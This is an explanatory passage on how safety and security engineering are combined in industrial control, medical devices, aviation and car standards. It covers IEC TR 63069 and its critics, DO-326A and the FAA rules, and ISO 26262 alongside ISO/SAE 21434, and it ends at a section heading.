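None of these documents fully explains how the two groups should work together. IEC's committee for industrial control had asked whether to manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated system, or separately. IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), was the answer. As a technical report, it gives guidance rather than requirements on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It defines a "safety domain" and a "security domain" as the work that assigned people do under each standard.

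Its central idea is the **security environment**, which it defines as the area in which all relevant security measures are in place and effective. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, reduces the method to four steps. At the depot they would go like this:

1. Security engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment, the study that lists attacks, rates them and derives security requirements. They decide on a separate zone, a one-way link, a locked cabinet and no logins from home.
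2. Together, these measures make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers carry out the hazard and risk analysis on the assumption that the measures work. They calculate the one failure in 500 from switches, relays and valves, and make no allowance for an intruder.
4. The rest of the safety work goes on as usual.

The third step follows from the first of the report's three guiding principles, under which security measures should protect the safety functions and evaluations of those functions "should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". The other two principles concern side effects, and Hunter paraphrases them as rules that safety features shouldn't increase security risk and that security measures shouldn't be unsafe. An emergency password for the safety controller could break the first of these rules, and an expired digital certificate that locks operators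 out could break the second.

Hunter paraphrases the first principle as saying that a system isn't safe if it isn't secure, which is almost word for word the slogan of people who count attacks among the causes of accidents. The report starts from the same premise but still divides the work. This division also solves the depot's arithmetic problem. Engineers could never approve a design if they had to assume that every attack succeeds, but the division lets them assume that none does and work as before.

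### What Ladkin and Thomas object to

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, had criticised drafts of the report for several years. He accepts recommending that security measures be effective, but objects to assuming they are effective when evaluating safety.

Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, gives the example of a control computer housed in a different building from the machine it controls, as is often done with turbines to limit the damage if the machine breaks up. Cables between the buildings carry sensor readings one way and commands the other, with repeaters to boost the signal. The engineers who design the link assume they are inside a security environment. They add an error-detecting code because electrical noise can garble a message, but they see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept the messages and replace them.

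A typical 32-bit error-detecting code lets through about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. But its formula is public, so the employee can calculate the right value for a false message and pass the check every time. A forger would need a secret key to get past encryption designed to detect tampering. The designers would have left out this inexpensive fix because the method let them assume that someone else had dealt with the problem.

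Ladkin's main objection in his 2019 message is about completeness. It would be reasonable to assume that the system is secure if somebody had tried to make sure of it, but he finds nothing in the method to suggest that anyone should check the threat assessment for gaps. If the depot's security engineers forget about the contractor's laptop, they choose no measure against it. The safety engineers then assume that the measures are sufficient, and the gap carries over into the safety argument without anyone having made a decision about it.

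Safety engineers also work from incomplete lists, since a hazard analysis can miss something. But an attacker looks for the gaps in a list, whereas accidents involve them only by chance.

In *IEC TR 63069*, a post to a mailing list for system safety specialists, the British software engineer Martyn Thomas (2019) writes that the definition, taken literally, describes an environment without any weakness that could affect safety. Everyone would like such an environment, he argues, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one or prove that they have it. He compares it to defining a "magic money tree". On the same list, Ladkin asked whether anyone knew of a real civilian system with such an impenetrable environment, since standards are supposed to reflect what industry can already do.

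Ladkin prefers the approach of ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and the people who might carry them out. Safety engineers can then see what the protection covers, and specialists can at least try to prove that the measures are enough against the listed threats. At the depot, for example, the safety argument might rest on protection against a former contractor and a criminal group, and a reader would notice that the list doesn't mention a current employee.

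Both critics repeated their objections at a safety symposium in York in 2020. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, calls the security environment "overly-strong" and the accompanying threat assessment incomplete. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, calls the report a "misleading guide" to the security of safety-critical digital systems.

The IET's code supports them on one point, although it doesn't name the report. The code says it is a misconception that engineers can secure an existing system by adding a protective shell and leaving the inside alone. Many security standards now assume that a capable and determined attacker will get through the protection, and they require ways to detect and respond to the attack. The attackers who reached the Triconex safety controllers got in through a connected control system, the kind of route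 a shell is supposed to close.

### The defence, and what it leaves standing

Hunter answered the critics on the same mailing list, speaking for himself rather than the working group. He said that the wording of a standard is often a compromise and that the committee could have phrased the sentence about assuming effective measures better. As he understood it, security specialists had to work with safety specialists until they were confident that the measures had minimised the risk to the safety system, before safety work could proceed on that basis. He also argued that nobody can be as certain about a security measure as engineers are about a safety function.

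Ladkin (2019) was not persuaded, and replied in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* that some of Hunter's colleagues in the working group meant the sentence literally, because they believe the two kinds of evaluation should have nothing to do with each other. He also disputed that merging the work is impractical, at least for electronic systems. Safety engineers draw diagrams to trace a failure back to its causes, using essentially the same technique that security engineers use to trace an attack back to its steps. He granted, however, that safety and security engineers mean different things by risk.

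Hunter's account is a reasonable defence of dividing the work but not of the published sentence, because someone who reads only the document will find the assumption without the conversation that is supposed to justify it. His later article makes the assumption look even weaker. He writes that, strictly speaking, whatever separates a safety system from other equipment should be as dependable as the safety system itself, so a firewall would need a SIL. In practice separation is neither perfect nor lasting, and he advises plants to prepare a safe response for when an intruder gets in, which a plant has little reason to do if it assumes its security measures are effective.

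The same argument applies to the depot's arithmetic. There is no evidence for assuming that attacks always succeed, which makes approval impossible, or that they never do, which makes approval meaningless against attackers. A more honest safety argument would give the one failure in 500 as a figure for accidents, list the threats that the security measures are meant to stop, and set a date for reviewing them. Two teams could write such an argument without merging.

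The committee seems to be moving in that direction. IEC is turning the report into a technical specification, IEC TS 63069. Ian Gibson, an Australian control and safety engineer, describes a committee draft in PERA's training module *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*. In this draft, the safety analysis comes first and identifies the worst consequences. Security engineers use these to make an initial assessment and divide the system into zones. If the risk is still too high, they make a detailed assessment. Engineers from both sides then combine the security and safety requirements, and repeat the process if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

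At the depot, the security engineers would first learn that the tank can overfill and that one valve prevents it, then look for ways an attacker could stop that valve from closing. Gibson adds that a company can validate and freeze a safety design, whereas security may deteriorate unless the company keeps patching. This makes an assumption that was checked only once hard to defend. But the draft was informative when he described it, so companies would have been free to ignore it.

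An earlier IEC document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), set out requirements and suggestions for coordinating safety and security work in industrial automation and control systems (IACS). IEC withdrew it in January 2025, after the committee began combining its contents with the technical report.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The dispute over one sentence of guidance matters more because it carried over into IEC 61508, which companies use to show that their safety systems are acceptable. In IEC standards, an assessor can refuse to accept a system that fails a requirement, marked by "shall", but a company may depart from a recommendation, marked by "should".

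Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition requires engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, the clause recommends a security threat analysis but does not require one. A depot whose hazard analysis includes "someone tampers with the overfill controller" may therefore conform without carrying out that analysis.

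Several national committees asked for better treatment of security in the third edition of IEC 61508. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) describes the two proposals that followed. Ladkin's own would have changed "should" to "shall" in two places where engineers consider security weaknesses during hazard and risk analysis. Any security requirements would also have had to address the weaknesses found, and the company would have had to fulfil those requirements. He called this a minimal response because it left the methods to other standards. The rival proposal would have been a step back from the 2010 edition, because it explicitly excluded security analysis from the standard, and from hazard and risk analysis in particular.

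The 2025 draft adopted neither proposal in full. It requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, in all relevant phases of the system's life. It sets no other requirements about malevolent action, and it doesn't cover the precautions that might keep unauthorised people from interfering with a safety system. The draft does describe protective measures as "essential" if an assessment finds a foreseeable security risk. But that sentence is in the scope, the opening clause that describes what a standard covers, where IEC's drafting rules don't allow requirements.

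IEC's final draft of Part 2, on hardware, contains the same exclusion. The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, has main clauses on design, testing, modification and verification, but none on security. An engineer looking there for protection against a forged network message would have to rely on rules written to prevent accidental errors.

Voting on the final draft of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists the edition as in development, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The catalogue entry places the security requirements in clause 7.4.2.3 but doesn't quote the clause. It therefore doesn't show whether a threat analysis is now compulsory once engineers find a foreseeable attack, a requirement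 central to Ladkin's proposal.

The new edition includes security in the hazard analysis, as Ladkin's side wanted, but leaves it out of most of the rest, as the other side wanted. It refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for how to coordinate safety and security. Until the replacement for that report arrives, engineers who follow the reference will find the assumption that Ladkin and Thomas objected to.

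### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law relies less on guidance. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers may sell a machine in the EU only if it meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. One of these is headed "protection against corruption", meaning damage to or tampering with software and data.

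A company that makes metal presses must design them so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't create a hazardous situation. It must identify the software and data on which a press's compliance with the safety requirements depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The press must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software or change to it, legitimate or not. Under a separate requirement, its control system must, where the risks call for it, withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation.

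IEC TS 63074 gained a clause on protection against corruption in 2023, the year the EU adopted its Machinery Regulation. The specification gives machine builders advice on authentication, network design and remote access. It concentrates on deliberate attacks, whereas the regulation covers accidental and intentional corruption in the same sentence.

The press maker can still give the work to two teams. One can calculate how often the light curtain's relays will fail while the other decides who may load new software. But the press maker signs a single declaration that the press meets the regulation, and that declaration covers both teams' work.

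## The case for counting attacks among the causes of accidents, and how aviation applies it

The person who signs the press maker's declaration vouches that the press is safe to use. If a stranger can start the press over the network, it isn't safe, whether the safety team or the security team overlooked the risk. Engineers who count attacks among the causes of accidents conclude that the two teams can stay separate but have to support one safety argument, which treats attacks the same way as stuck relays and tired operators.

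### Adding an attacker to a safety case

Supporters call this approach security-informed safety. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud set it out in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They start from the **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, among others, require one. Engineers break a broad claim, such as "this device is safe", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for test results, failure records or calculations to support it.

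Bloomfield and colleagues sketch a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, then mark the claims that an attacker would invalidate. Suppose a hospital pump pushes a painkiller from a syringe into a patient's vein. The nurse enters a dose in milligrams per hour. The pump converts the dose to a plunger speed using the drug's concentration, which it looks up in a list that the pharmacy sends over the hospital's wireless network. A second processor, the monitor, measures the flow and stops the motor if the patient is getting too much.

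| Claim | Why the engineers believe it |
|---|---|
| The controller and the monitor won't fail together | They have separate processors and power supplies |
| The pump on the ward runs the software that the assessors tested | The pump compares a checksum at every start |
| The concentration is right | A second pharmacist checks the list, and the pump rejects any concentration that no product has |
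| The pump will stay safe for ten years | Wear tests and a maintenance schedule |
| If something goes wrong, the pump stops and sounds an alarm | Tests with deliberately broken parts |

This case holds up fairly well against accidental failures. Suppose the controller gives an overdose once in 10,000 infusions and the monitor misses an overdose once in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a patient gets an unstopped overdose once in 10 million infusions. But both processors get their updates from the same hospital server, and an intruder on that server can alter both in one night, on every pump in the building. A faulty official update could also reach both, so a careful engineer would have worried about the server anyway. But the manufacturer tests official updates, and a bug would have to disable both processors in matching ways by chance.

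The checksum, a number calculated from the software, shows whether copying has damaged the file, but anyone who can replace the software can usually replace the stored checksum too. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the claim that the delivered device matches the tested one particularly important for security. The possibility of an attack also makes the evidence less certain. Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in their tools, but developers who consider attacks must also ask whether someone has rigged the compiler to insert extra code or an analysis tool to omit findings.

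An intruder can cause an overdose without touching the pump. Suppose the syringe holds 10 milligrams per millilitre and the intruder changes its entry in the pharmacy's list to 1. Both strengths are real products, so the pump accepts the new figure. The nurse enters 2 milligrams per hour, the pump delivers 2 millilitres per hour, and the patient gets 20 milligrams per hour. The monitor uses the same list, so it registers the flow as correct. Neither processor has failed, and the software on both is unaltered.

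Attacks weaken the claim about the next ten years in a different way, because wear tests show how long the rubber seals will last but not how long the protection against attackers will. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore add a claim that someone will detect and respond to malicious events after delivery. They warn that this may reduce how long owners can keep their equipment, so a hospital might have to scrap a pump that is still mechanically sound.

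Even stopping isn't always safe. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, point out that designers often make trains and power plants stop when something may be wrong, which makes it easy for an attacker to shut them down. An intruder who can trigger the pump's alarm can stop every pump on the ward. A patient on a painkiller would spend the night in pain, but one whose blood pressure depends on a continuous drug could die. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that designers have to plan for recovery as well as a safe stop.

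Part of the safety case remains valid when attacks are considered. The syringe holds 50 millilitres, and no message can make it hold more. The list of hazards also stays the same, since an overdose is the same hazard whoever causes it. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, attacks change the judgement of how likely a hazard is to end in an accident.

They found that a significant part of a safety case would have to address security explicitly, and that this would sometimes force changes to the design. They also expected trouble with the British test that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable, because this is hard to show for security risks. Netkachova and Bloomfield go further and call a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". They also argue that customers don't want to pay for two separate assessments, or to discover late in a project that safety and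 security requirements conflict.

The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. The pump example is enough to show that claims fail once there is an attacker, because a logical point like this needs only one example. Showing that a combined case saves money or prevents accidents would require evidence from real projects. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a skeleton case, an eight-step method for assessing risk and their own consulting experience, but no comparison with projects that treated safety and security separately.

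### An intact safety function that is no longer enough

Ladkin (2016), in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to the system safety mailing list, argues that the old argument can fail even if nobody can tamper with safety functions such as the pump's monitor or the fuel depot's overfill controller. Safety functions may be perfect and uncompromised, he writes, and still be "insufficient to inhibit an unacceptable risk due to intruder activity". Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, explains that an intruder may be able to make the safety function act more often than the safety argument assumed.

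The depot's target of one overfill in 10,000 years assumes that the safety controller has to act once in 20 years and fails on one demand in 500. If an intruder gets into the ordinary control computer and makes it keep pumping every day, the safety controller is still intact, but it has to close the valve every day instead of once in 20 years.

How often the tank overfills depends on why the valve fails. If each closure has a separate one-in-500 chance of failing, perhaps because the valve sometimes can't close against the full flow, the tank overfills after 500 days on average. The one-in-500 chance may instead come from a part that sticks once in 250 years and stays stuck until the yearly test. The test comes six months later on average, so the part is out of action one five-hundredth of the time. With daily demands, the tank would overfill on the day the part stuck, or once in 250 years.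 That is still 40 times as often as the company accepted.

Staff should notice a safety valve that closes every day, so the intruder probably wouldn't get 500 days. But they might blame the level switch, as staff at the Saudi plant blamed a mechanical glitch. Either way, engineers can't make the calculation valid by protecting only the safety controller, because the rate of demands depends on the ordinary control computer. It therefore matters that IEC 61508 deals with malevolent action mainly in the hazard analysis, where engineers estimate that rate.

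Driscoll (2016), an engineer at Honeywell, replied in the same discussion with a different argument for joining the two subjects. He wrote that when designers must keep failures below about one in ten million, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan", with Murphy standing for bad luck and Satan for a human enemy. At such low rates, designers have to allow for almost anything chance could produce, including the worst an attacker could do. If a system is open to safety-relevant attacks, its safety claims were therefore never justified, even if nobody attacks it. His one exception is coordinated attacks on components that would fail independently by chance.

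The earlier centrifuge example supports his argument. Overwriting the centrifuge's speed limit with random bytes produced a plausible but dangerous value about once in 600,000 times. A designer can ignore that risk if the target is one failure in a thousand, but not if it is one in ten million, unless stray writes are themselves rare.

The link between the turbine buildings is a counterexample. If electrical noise garbles one message an hour, a false message gets past the error-detecting code about once in 490,000 years. That rate would meet any safety target, yet an employee with access to the cable can forge a message that passes the check every time, without coordinating anything. Careful safety design protects against many attacks, but Driscoll's exception is too narrow. Airliner regulators, who work at the failure rates he had in mind, reached the same conclusion.

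### What DO-178C covers and leaves out

Designers of a large airliner must make any failure that would destroy it extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so the industry relies on the design assurance levels described earlier. RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, publishes the software standard for these levels as DO-178C. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

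DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A and none at level E. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They test against the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and either the speed is low or the pilot has overridden the speed limit. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome.

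Developers can meet every objective in DO-178C and still leave the aircraft open to attack, because the standard covers mistakes in building software and doesn't require an analysis of who might attack it. If a forged signal reports that the wheels are on the ground, the program will allow reverse thrust in the air and still meet its requirements, unless one of them is to check where the signal came from.

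RTCA and EUROCAE covered the gap with separate documents.

| US number | European number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | ED-12C | Developing and checking software for aircraft |
| DO-326A | ED-202A | The security process that a manufacturer follows to get a design approved |
| DO-356A | ED-203A | Methods for carrying out that process |
| DO-355A | ED-204A | Keeping the protection effective once the aircraft is in service |

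Aviation has separate documents, and often separate specialists, for software safety and security. It still applies security-informed safety, because both sets of work start from possible harm to the aircraft and lead to a single approval.

### Intentional unauthorized electronic interaction

The central term in the security documents is "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction." The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) takes the term's definition from RTCA's glossary. The term covers human action that could affect an aircraft when someone without authority accesses, blocks, alters or otherwise misuses its information or system interfaces. It includes malware and effects that reach the aircraft from outside systems, but not physical attacks, a category in which the definition places electromagnetic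 jamming.

The definition therefore covers a mechanic who loads altered software from a laptop but not one who cuts a bundle of wires, even if both disable the same thrust reverser. Other federal agencies deal with cut wires and contaminated fuel. The division is practical because fences and background checks protect better against someone with wire cutters than software changes do, but an attacker can choose whichever route is less well guarded.

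For the thrust reverser, the manufacturer would first list the threat conditions, the dangerous states that an attack could cause, such as reverse thrust in flight. It would rate the severity of each one, then look for ways an attacker could cause it (through the maintenance laptop, the wireless link at the airport gate, or the passengers' internet connection) and judge how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness. It might then separate the passenger network from the controls and make the controller accept only software with a valid digital signature. Finally, it would write instructions for the airline, because the signature does not protect the controller if the airline lets the signing keys leak. The FAA uses the same sequence to explain what its proposed rule would require.

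This approach avoids the depot's problem of having to assume that attacks always succeed or never do. Engineers judge how likely an attack is to succeed, and the regulator decides whether to accept their judgement. The approach does not itself show whether such judgements are sound.

### Rules written one aircraft at a time

The FAA decided that the US rules requiring safe systems in airliners didn't cover attacks, though they would if Driscoll were entirely right. Beginning with the Boeing 787, it has addressed attacks through special conditions, which are rules for a single design with a new feature that the general rules don't cover.

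Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2015), a notice about the Boeing 767-2C, shows the reasoning. The aircraft's new network could connect to previously isolated data networks, and neither the regulations nor the usual safety assessment methods dealt with the weaknesses this might create. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) makes almost the same point about the Boeing 757-200, which entered service in 1983, after Honeywell applied to give it new electronics that could connect to airline networks, wireless devices and satellite links.

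Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronics from unauthorised outside access, including access that maintenance makes possible. It must identify and assess the threats, put effective protection in place, and give airlines procedures for keeping that protection working, even after later modifications. The FAA didn't ask for comments in advance because it had published essentially the same requirements several times before and received no substantive comments.

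The FAA issued 68 of these conditions between 2013 and 2022, and each time it had to describe the same feature as "novel or unusual". It estimates that each one takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs the agency about $13,500. It is more concerned about inconsistency, since rules written project by project can come to differ from one another and from those of other countries.

Europe adopted a general rule first. An FAA working group that included European officials recommended one in 2016, and EASA adopted the group's wording in July 2020 for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. EASA also wrote provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters, but the FAA thinks its existing rules are enough for those.

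In August 2024 the FAA proposed its own version for parts 25, 33 and 35 of its regulations, which cover large airliners, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to protect an aircraft's equipment, systems and networks, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", from unauthorised interactions that could harm its safety. The quoted phrase is there because an attack can spread from one system to another. An entertainment system that can't affect the flight by itself still matters if it gives an intruder a way into a system that can.

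Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. The delay probably adds more paperwork than risk, because the proposal would turn current practice into a general rule. But neither the special conditions nor the proposal does much for aircraft that are already flying and not being modified.

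### Locking the network ports on Bombardier jets

Regulators issue airworthiness directives to order owners of aircraft in service to correct an unsafe condition. EASA used one to remove software version L104 from the A320. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) applies the same kind of order to a security weakness.

The directive concerns two models of Bombardier business jet, the BD-700-1A10 and BD-700-1A11. Defects in the locking features of some of their network interfaces could allow unapproved access. Canada's regulator ordered new locking features in January 2025, and the FAA sent an emergency version of the directive to US owners that July. The FAA published the directive in the Federal Register in February 2026, with six months to comply. It covers 1,313 aircraft on the US register, and the fix costs $887 per aircraft, including an hour's work and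 $802 in parts.

Nothing on these jets had worn out, and the directive doesn't mention an accident, anyone using an open port, or a flight control that an intruder could reach. The FAA still called the missing locks an "unsafe condition", the term it would use for a cracked wing spar, and so treated a security weakness as an airworthiness defect in its own right. It also skipped the usual public comment period, because waiting for comments before owners had fitted the locks would have been "detrimental to transportation security".

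The timing is less impressive, because the manufacturer had published a fix three years before the FAA made it compulsory. The directive gives credit to owners who had already done the work under Bombardier service bulletins, the earliest of which date from July 2022. Because the directive leaves out what the ports connect to, an outsider can't judge whether six months was prudent or generous.

### What GAO found

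In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the FAA's methods with seven practices drawn from federal and industry guidance. These included identifying threats, testing protections and monitoring them afterwards. The FAA's approval process for aircraft matched all seven, both in its current form and under the proposed rule.

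GAO found the shortfalls in other areas. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees security at airports and airlines, was using a 2018 cybersecurity plan that didn't specify which of its offices were responsible for what. The FAA had fully met only three of seven objectives for protecting its own networks, and it hadn't reported all of its cybersecurity spending. The two agencies' parent departments accepted GAO's five recommendations.

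The good result for aircraft approval is limited, because GAO compared documents and procedures with a list of good practice and didn't try to break into an aircraft. It also noted that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that fly and monitor an aircraft. That is reassuring after years of connected airliners, but it doesn't show how far the protections explain it and how far a lack of serious attempts does.

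Public demonstrations don't settle the matter either. In 2013 the researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show radio signals changing an aircraft's course, speed and height. News reports described this as hijacking a plane with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield use the episode to argue that a proper safety case can rebut a false alarm as well as reveal a real weakness. They think a close look at the simulation would show that it was unrealistic and that the attack wouldn't work on certified equipment. They may well be right, but they don't set out their analysis.

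An attacker may not need to get into an aircraft's controls to endanger it. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a second report published in September, found that the text messages pilots and controllers exchange can be intercepted and forged. Someone could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. GAO also found that the FAA hadn't finished assessing the risks from jamming and from spoofing, the sending of false signals. Like the pump with the altered drug list, the aircraft would be working as designed but on false information. Its manufacturer can't solve this alone, because the aircraft and air traffic control must each be able to prove their identity to the other.

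### The losses that drop out

Safety rules that count attacks among the causes of accidents cover only attacks that can cause one. The FAA gives the example of onboard devices that process passengers' credit cards. Using one to steal card numbers is a serious crime, but it falls under other laws. The airworthiness rules apply only if the device also offers a way into systems that affect the flight.

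The same goes for an attack that wipes an airline's crew schedules and grounds its fleet for a week. The airline could lose more money than it would from a minor accident, but the safety case for its aircraft would be unaffected.

Bloomfield and colleagues are less strict than the aviation rules about limiting security to threats to safety. They divide the claim that a system is safe and secure into issues of safety only, security only, and both, and the shared issues are the main ones that change a safety case. But they also suggest claims about protecting information that is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm that a competitor would like to copy. The FAA couldn't easily do the same, because its power to set design standards comes from a law about safe flight. Supporters of extending safety-critical engineering to missions and security think it is a mistake to stop at safety.

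## How car standards run safety and security side by side

The car industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires engineers to rate lost money, stranded drivers and leaked personal data as well as crashes. But it is separate from the safety standard, ISO 26262, and manufacturers work through the two in parallel. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and SAE International is an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The safety standard came out in 2011 and the security standard in 2021, after researchers had attacked real cars.

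### Attacks on real cars

The computers that run a car's engine, brakes, locks and radio exchange messages over a shared network called CAN (Controller Area Network). All modern cars rely on it, and the law requires a way to plug into it (Foster and Koscher, 2015). Every computer on the network receives every message, and nothing in a message proves who sent it. A brake computer therefore can't distinguish a genuine request from a forged one.

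In 2010 Karl Koscher, Tadayoshi Kohno, Stefan Savage and others at two American universities tested how much damage an attacker could do by sending forged messages to a car's electronics. They plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under the dashboard, recorded the car's normal messages, then sent altered and random ones and watched how the car reacted. They tested the car first on stands and later on a disused runway. Scientific American reports that they could disable the brakes, brake individual wheels and stop the engine, whatever the driver did.

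In 2011 the team, this time with Stephen Checkoway as lead author, looked for ways to attack a car from outside, because a manufacturer could object that anyone inside with a laptop could just as easily cut a brake hose. They were able to take over the car through a doctored music file on a CD, a garage's diagnostic tool, a Bluetooth connection or a call to the car's built-in phone. The phone attack used the same programming mistake as in the centrifuge. One layer of the code accepted packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the next assumed that none would exceed about 100. The team presented its work to a US National Academies committee on unintended acceleration, the complaint behind the Toyota trial.

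In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a highway near St Louis. They reached its entertainment system over the mobile phone network, and it accepted commands without a password. From there they rewrote the software of a chip that could send CAN messages, and they disabled the accelerator from a house some ten miles away. At low speed they could also slam on the brakes or disable them. They couldn't do this at highway speed because, as an ordinary safety precaution, the brake computer accepted the diagnostic commands they used only when the car was moving slowly. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

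More recent attacks often go through functions that manufacturers build in for their own staff. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reviews ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. Ten attacks that researchers chose to publish aren't enough to estimate how many of today's cars are vulnerable, but they suggest that strong encryption alone would leave the most common routes open.

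### Unintended braking as a malfunction

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, defines a hazard more narrowly than most engineers would. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the definition as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning either a failure or behaviour the designers didn't intend.

Suppose a car's brake computer applies full pressure when nobody has asked for it. Safety engineers combine this malfunction with each situation the car might be in, and rate each combination in three ways.

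| Rating | Scale | Full braking in fast, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) | S3, because the car behind may hit it at speed |
| Exposure: how often the car is in such a situation | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) | E4, because people drive in traffic every day |
| Controllability: whether the people involved can avoid the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | C3, because the driver behind has almost no warning |

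A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL, the integrity level for cars. Leaving aside the zero classes, the table gives the same result as adding up the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the company's normal quality management is enough. Unintended braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets ASIL D. If the brakes misbehaved only in a situation that cars are rarely in, rated E2, the total would be 8 and the hazard would get ASIL B, even though the crash would be just as deadly.

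The engineers assume that the brake computer fails instead of rating how likely that is, and the ASIL then determines how hard they must work to make the failure rare. For ASIL D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

The first resulting requirement is a safety goal. For instance, an ASIL D goal might be that the car must never brake harder than the driver or an assistance system has requested. Engineers then break the goal down into requirements for particular parts. A second processor might check the first one's commands. Each brake message might carry a checksum and a running number so that the receiver can detect garbled or missing messages. If the checks find a fault, the computer might switch off its own braking functions and leave the driver with the pedal and hydraulics.

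### Unintended braking as an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the same function with a threat analysis and risk assessment. Security engineers start from an asset, which is something an attacker might want to tamper with. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses braking as an example. The asset is the communication between the car's computers and the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity. The damage scenario is a high-speed collision after unintended full braking. The threat scenario is that someone causes this by sending forged CAN messages to the brake computer.

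The engineers rate the damage in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, whose S3 class corresponds to "severe", so both teams give the crash the same severity. The forged messages contain no information about the driver, so the engineers rate the privacy damage as negligible.

Next, the engineers list the paths an attacker could take, such as breaking into the phone unit and sending brake messages from there. They rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. The standard does not require a particular rating method but gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for each factor that makes an attack harder. According to Breier and Hou, a total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

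Suppose that nobody has yet broken into this phone unit. Then a skilled attacker publishes instructions and a ready-made program.

| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, over the phone network: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
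| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 27, very low feasibility | 4, high feasibility |

The engineers combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 2 if the feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. The risk value of the braking attack therefore rises from 2 to 5 even though the car's code has not changed. Breier and Hou found that one technique, an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs the check on new software, can receive any of the four feasibility ratings depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker.

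The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. To reduce it, the company might require a code on each brake message that only a holder of a secret key can calculate, a filter that stops the phone unit from sending brake commands, and a brake computer that accepts only signed software. The safety team's checksum would not help with any of this because, as Ladkin said of the turbine link, a forger can calculate a checksum too.

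### Where the ratings part company

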